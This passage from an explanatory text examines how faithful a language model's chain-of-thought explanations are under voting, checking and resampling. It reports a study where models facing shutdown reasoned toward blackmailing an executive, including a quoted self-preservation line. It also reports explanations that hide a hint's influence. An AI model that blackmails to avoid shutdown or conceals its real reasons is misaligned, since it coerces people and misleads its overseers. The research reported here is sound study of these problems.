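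A program could also give the model the winning answer and ask for a new explanation. This changes the prompt, so the explanation may not resemble anything the model would write on its way to that answer. In an example from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), a model asked to imitate a student's error correctly worked out 18, then changed the calculation without justification to reach the required incorrect answer, 36. Such explanations can still persuade. When *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) prompted models to defend a given choice "no matter what", the resulting one-sided arguments changed how plausible people and other models judged an answer to be.

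*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) instead builds an explanation from steps that many sampled outputs share, and drops the rare ones. This can remove isolated errors, but also an unusual step that a correct argument needs. For most purposes, it is probably least misleading to show a randomly chosen output that supports the chosen answer, along with the vote shares of all the answers.

### Right answers from wrong steps

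A vote counts an output in full even if its explanation is wrong. Suppose U3 and V2 contain errors and the other explanations are sound. Then 0.22 of B's marginal of 0.40 comes from flawed explanations. B still wins the vote, but if only sound explanations counted, C would win with 0.36 to B's 0.18. More samples would not help, because about 55% of the votes for B would still come from flawed explanations.

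In 2022, Ye and Durrett measured whether explanations were factual, meaning that they agreed with the passage in the question, and consistent, meaning that a reader would conclude that the answer followed from them. One inconsistent explanation correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, then named Atzerodt as the older man. The table gives percentages for their synthetic reading task.

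| Model and order | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| InstructGPT, answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002, answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

Explanations written after the answer nearly always fitted it, but they misstated the passage more often than explanations written before it. This is another reason to be wary of explanations written to fit an answer chosen by vote. The published figures imply that, when the explanation came first, about 16% of InstructGPT's correct answers and 2% of text-davinci-002's followed an explanation that misstated the passage.

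Checking explanations can improve answers. When Ye and Durrett chose the first of InstructGPT's five most probable answers that had a factual explanation, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. On this task, a program could check every statement in an explanation against the passage, which is rarely possible on other tasks.

More recent models still reach right answers by wrong steps. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions by Llama and Qwen models. They chose an answer by weighted vote, then took the solution supporting it that a separate reward model scored highest. Even with this selection method, drawing more samples did not make flawed solutions with correct answers much less common.

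Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions into six types. In a numerical coincidence, for example, a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets the correct 1/4. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it. Mang and colleagues also made the model answer without an explanation and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They suggest that the model had probably memorised some answers during training.

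They then tested leading models on 32 problems that a smaller model had only ever solved by flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems because of how they chose the set.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from supplied text, found that 49.5% of explanations with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model relied on outside knowledge that happened to be right, and sometimes it corrected itself later.

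An error in an explanation does not always undermine its conclusion. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error. In eight of these, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring. Seven errors concerned side claims, and another seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the result. The other two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model wrongly assumed that two quantities were equal. They were about 11.79 and 11.85, but the question asked how many quantities were below 14, so the count was still right.

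The same study suggests that a checker should assess explanations without being told which answer won the vote. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models solutions with wrong answers and described each wrong answer as known to be correct. The models flagged errors in these solutions 39 percentage points less often than when they were given no reference answer. If the vote picks a wrong answer, a checker that treats it as correct could miss errors in the same way.

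### Confidence from stable explanations

Becker and Soatto used the quality of explanations to estimate how confident a model should be. They sampled several explanations and used the model to estimate how likely it was that the question logically supported each one. As in Yu and colleagues' EASE, these estimates weight the answer probabilities that follow each explanation, but Becker and Soatto rescaled the weights to add up to 1 so that each answer's weighted total can serve as a confidence.

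The weights are meant to reduce the influence of explanations such as "the answer is always (a)", which can make the model very sure of an answer without giving a reason for it. In the small model, with the first step as the explanation and many samples, weighting U by 0.5 and V by 1 lowers confidence in B from 0.40 to 0.31 and raises confidence in C from 0.36 to 0.51.

Across five multiple-choice datasets, with five samples per question, the method's AUROC averaged 0.859 for GPT-4, compared with 0.801 for vote shares. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the averages were closer, at 0.800 for the method and 0.789 for vote shares, and the method's confidence was less well calibrated than the vote shares.

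The weights contributed little to these results. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, using the answer probabilities with equal weights gave an average AUROC of about 0.81, almost the same as the full method. Using the weights without the answer probabilities gave 0.77. EASE showed a similar pattern for accuracy.

### Which steps change the answer

A valid explanation can still give a poor idea of what led the model to its answer. Researchers can investigate this by cutting an explanation off at some point, sampling many continuations and counting how often each answer appears. In the small model, B has a probability of 0.40 before the first step. Writing U raises it to 0.60, and writing V lowers it to 0.10.

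In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a test in which an AI system learns that a company plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the executive responsible. They collected 20 explanations that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. A model often repeats a deleted idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They then compared the resulting decisions with the originals.

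Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on the decision, though a reader might reasonably have taken them as the motive. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues caution that they examined only text, so they cannot rule out self-preservation as an influence inside the model.

They also studied influences that an explanation doesn't mention. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 explanations that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of each explanation and sampled new continuations. The more of the explanation they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had apparently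 biased many small choices, so there was often no single false step for a reader to find.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of an explanation changed the probability of the final answer, using 50 continuations per step. For Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only about 2% of steps clearly changed it by more than ten percentage points. In one explanation, two sentences suggested checking for a mistake. The first had no effect, but the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Models that read the explanations were poor at identifying the influential steps, especially when the final answer was correct.

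A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. In the bus problem, the model has to subtract 8 at some point. If it always does so, the probability of the answer 20 is the same before and after it writes "23 − 8 = 15".

Resampling takes a lot of compute, and its results are easy to misread. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 1.77 billion tokens to study 100 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. It resampled along greedy explanations and found that most of the apparent jumps in answer probabilities came from too few samples. With hundreds of samples per position, the probabilities changed smoothly except at a few forking points. With 20 samples, the estimate of a probability near one half has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a jump of that size may be chance.

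Continuations that start later in an explanation can also succeed more often simply because less work remains. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Across 178 pairings of a mathematics problem with a small model, only one partial explanation met the study's test for a benefit that a fresh attempt could not match, though partial explanations often saved tokens.

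### Why this particular output

Looking at one explanation is most justified when someone asks why a particular output gave the answer it did. The model computed the probabilities of the answer's tokens from the explanation it had just written, and other explanations it might have written played no part. In the small model, greedy decoding returns A because the text already contains U and U1, even if the model would rarely sample them.

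*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the written tokens play an important part in producing the answer but do not faithfully explain the model's computation. Other studies support this distinction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports sometimes being able to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before the model had written any explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that switched arguments to justify answering "no" to two opposing questions.

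Resampling after a change to the model or prompt shows what the model would tend to do, but not what one particular output would have been. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) addresses the latter by keeping the randomness fixed. A program can sample a token by adding a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log probability and picking the token with the highest total. Reusing the same random numbers after the change gives a counterfactual version of the original output.

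Suppose the random numbers are 0.2 for U and 1.0 for V. U's total is then −0.31 and V's is 0.08, so the small model picks V. If a new prompt raised U's probability from 0.60 to 0.65, fresh samples would start with U 65% of the time, but the replay would still pick V, because V's total would be −0.05 and U's would be −0.23. At a probability of 0.80, the replay would switch to U.

This result depends on how the program samples tokens, because other sampling methods can have the same probabilities but give different replays. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the Gumbel method partly because it keeps the original token unless the change raises another token's probability relative to the original's.

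When the answer is chosen by vote, it may not depend on any single explanation. In the earlier example, B won with five votes to C's three and A's two. If any one of B's five outputs had been missing, B would still have won by four votes to three.
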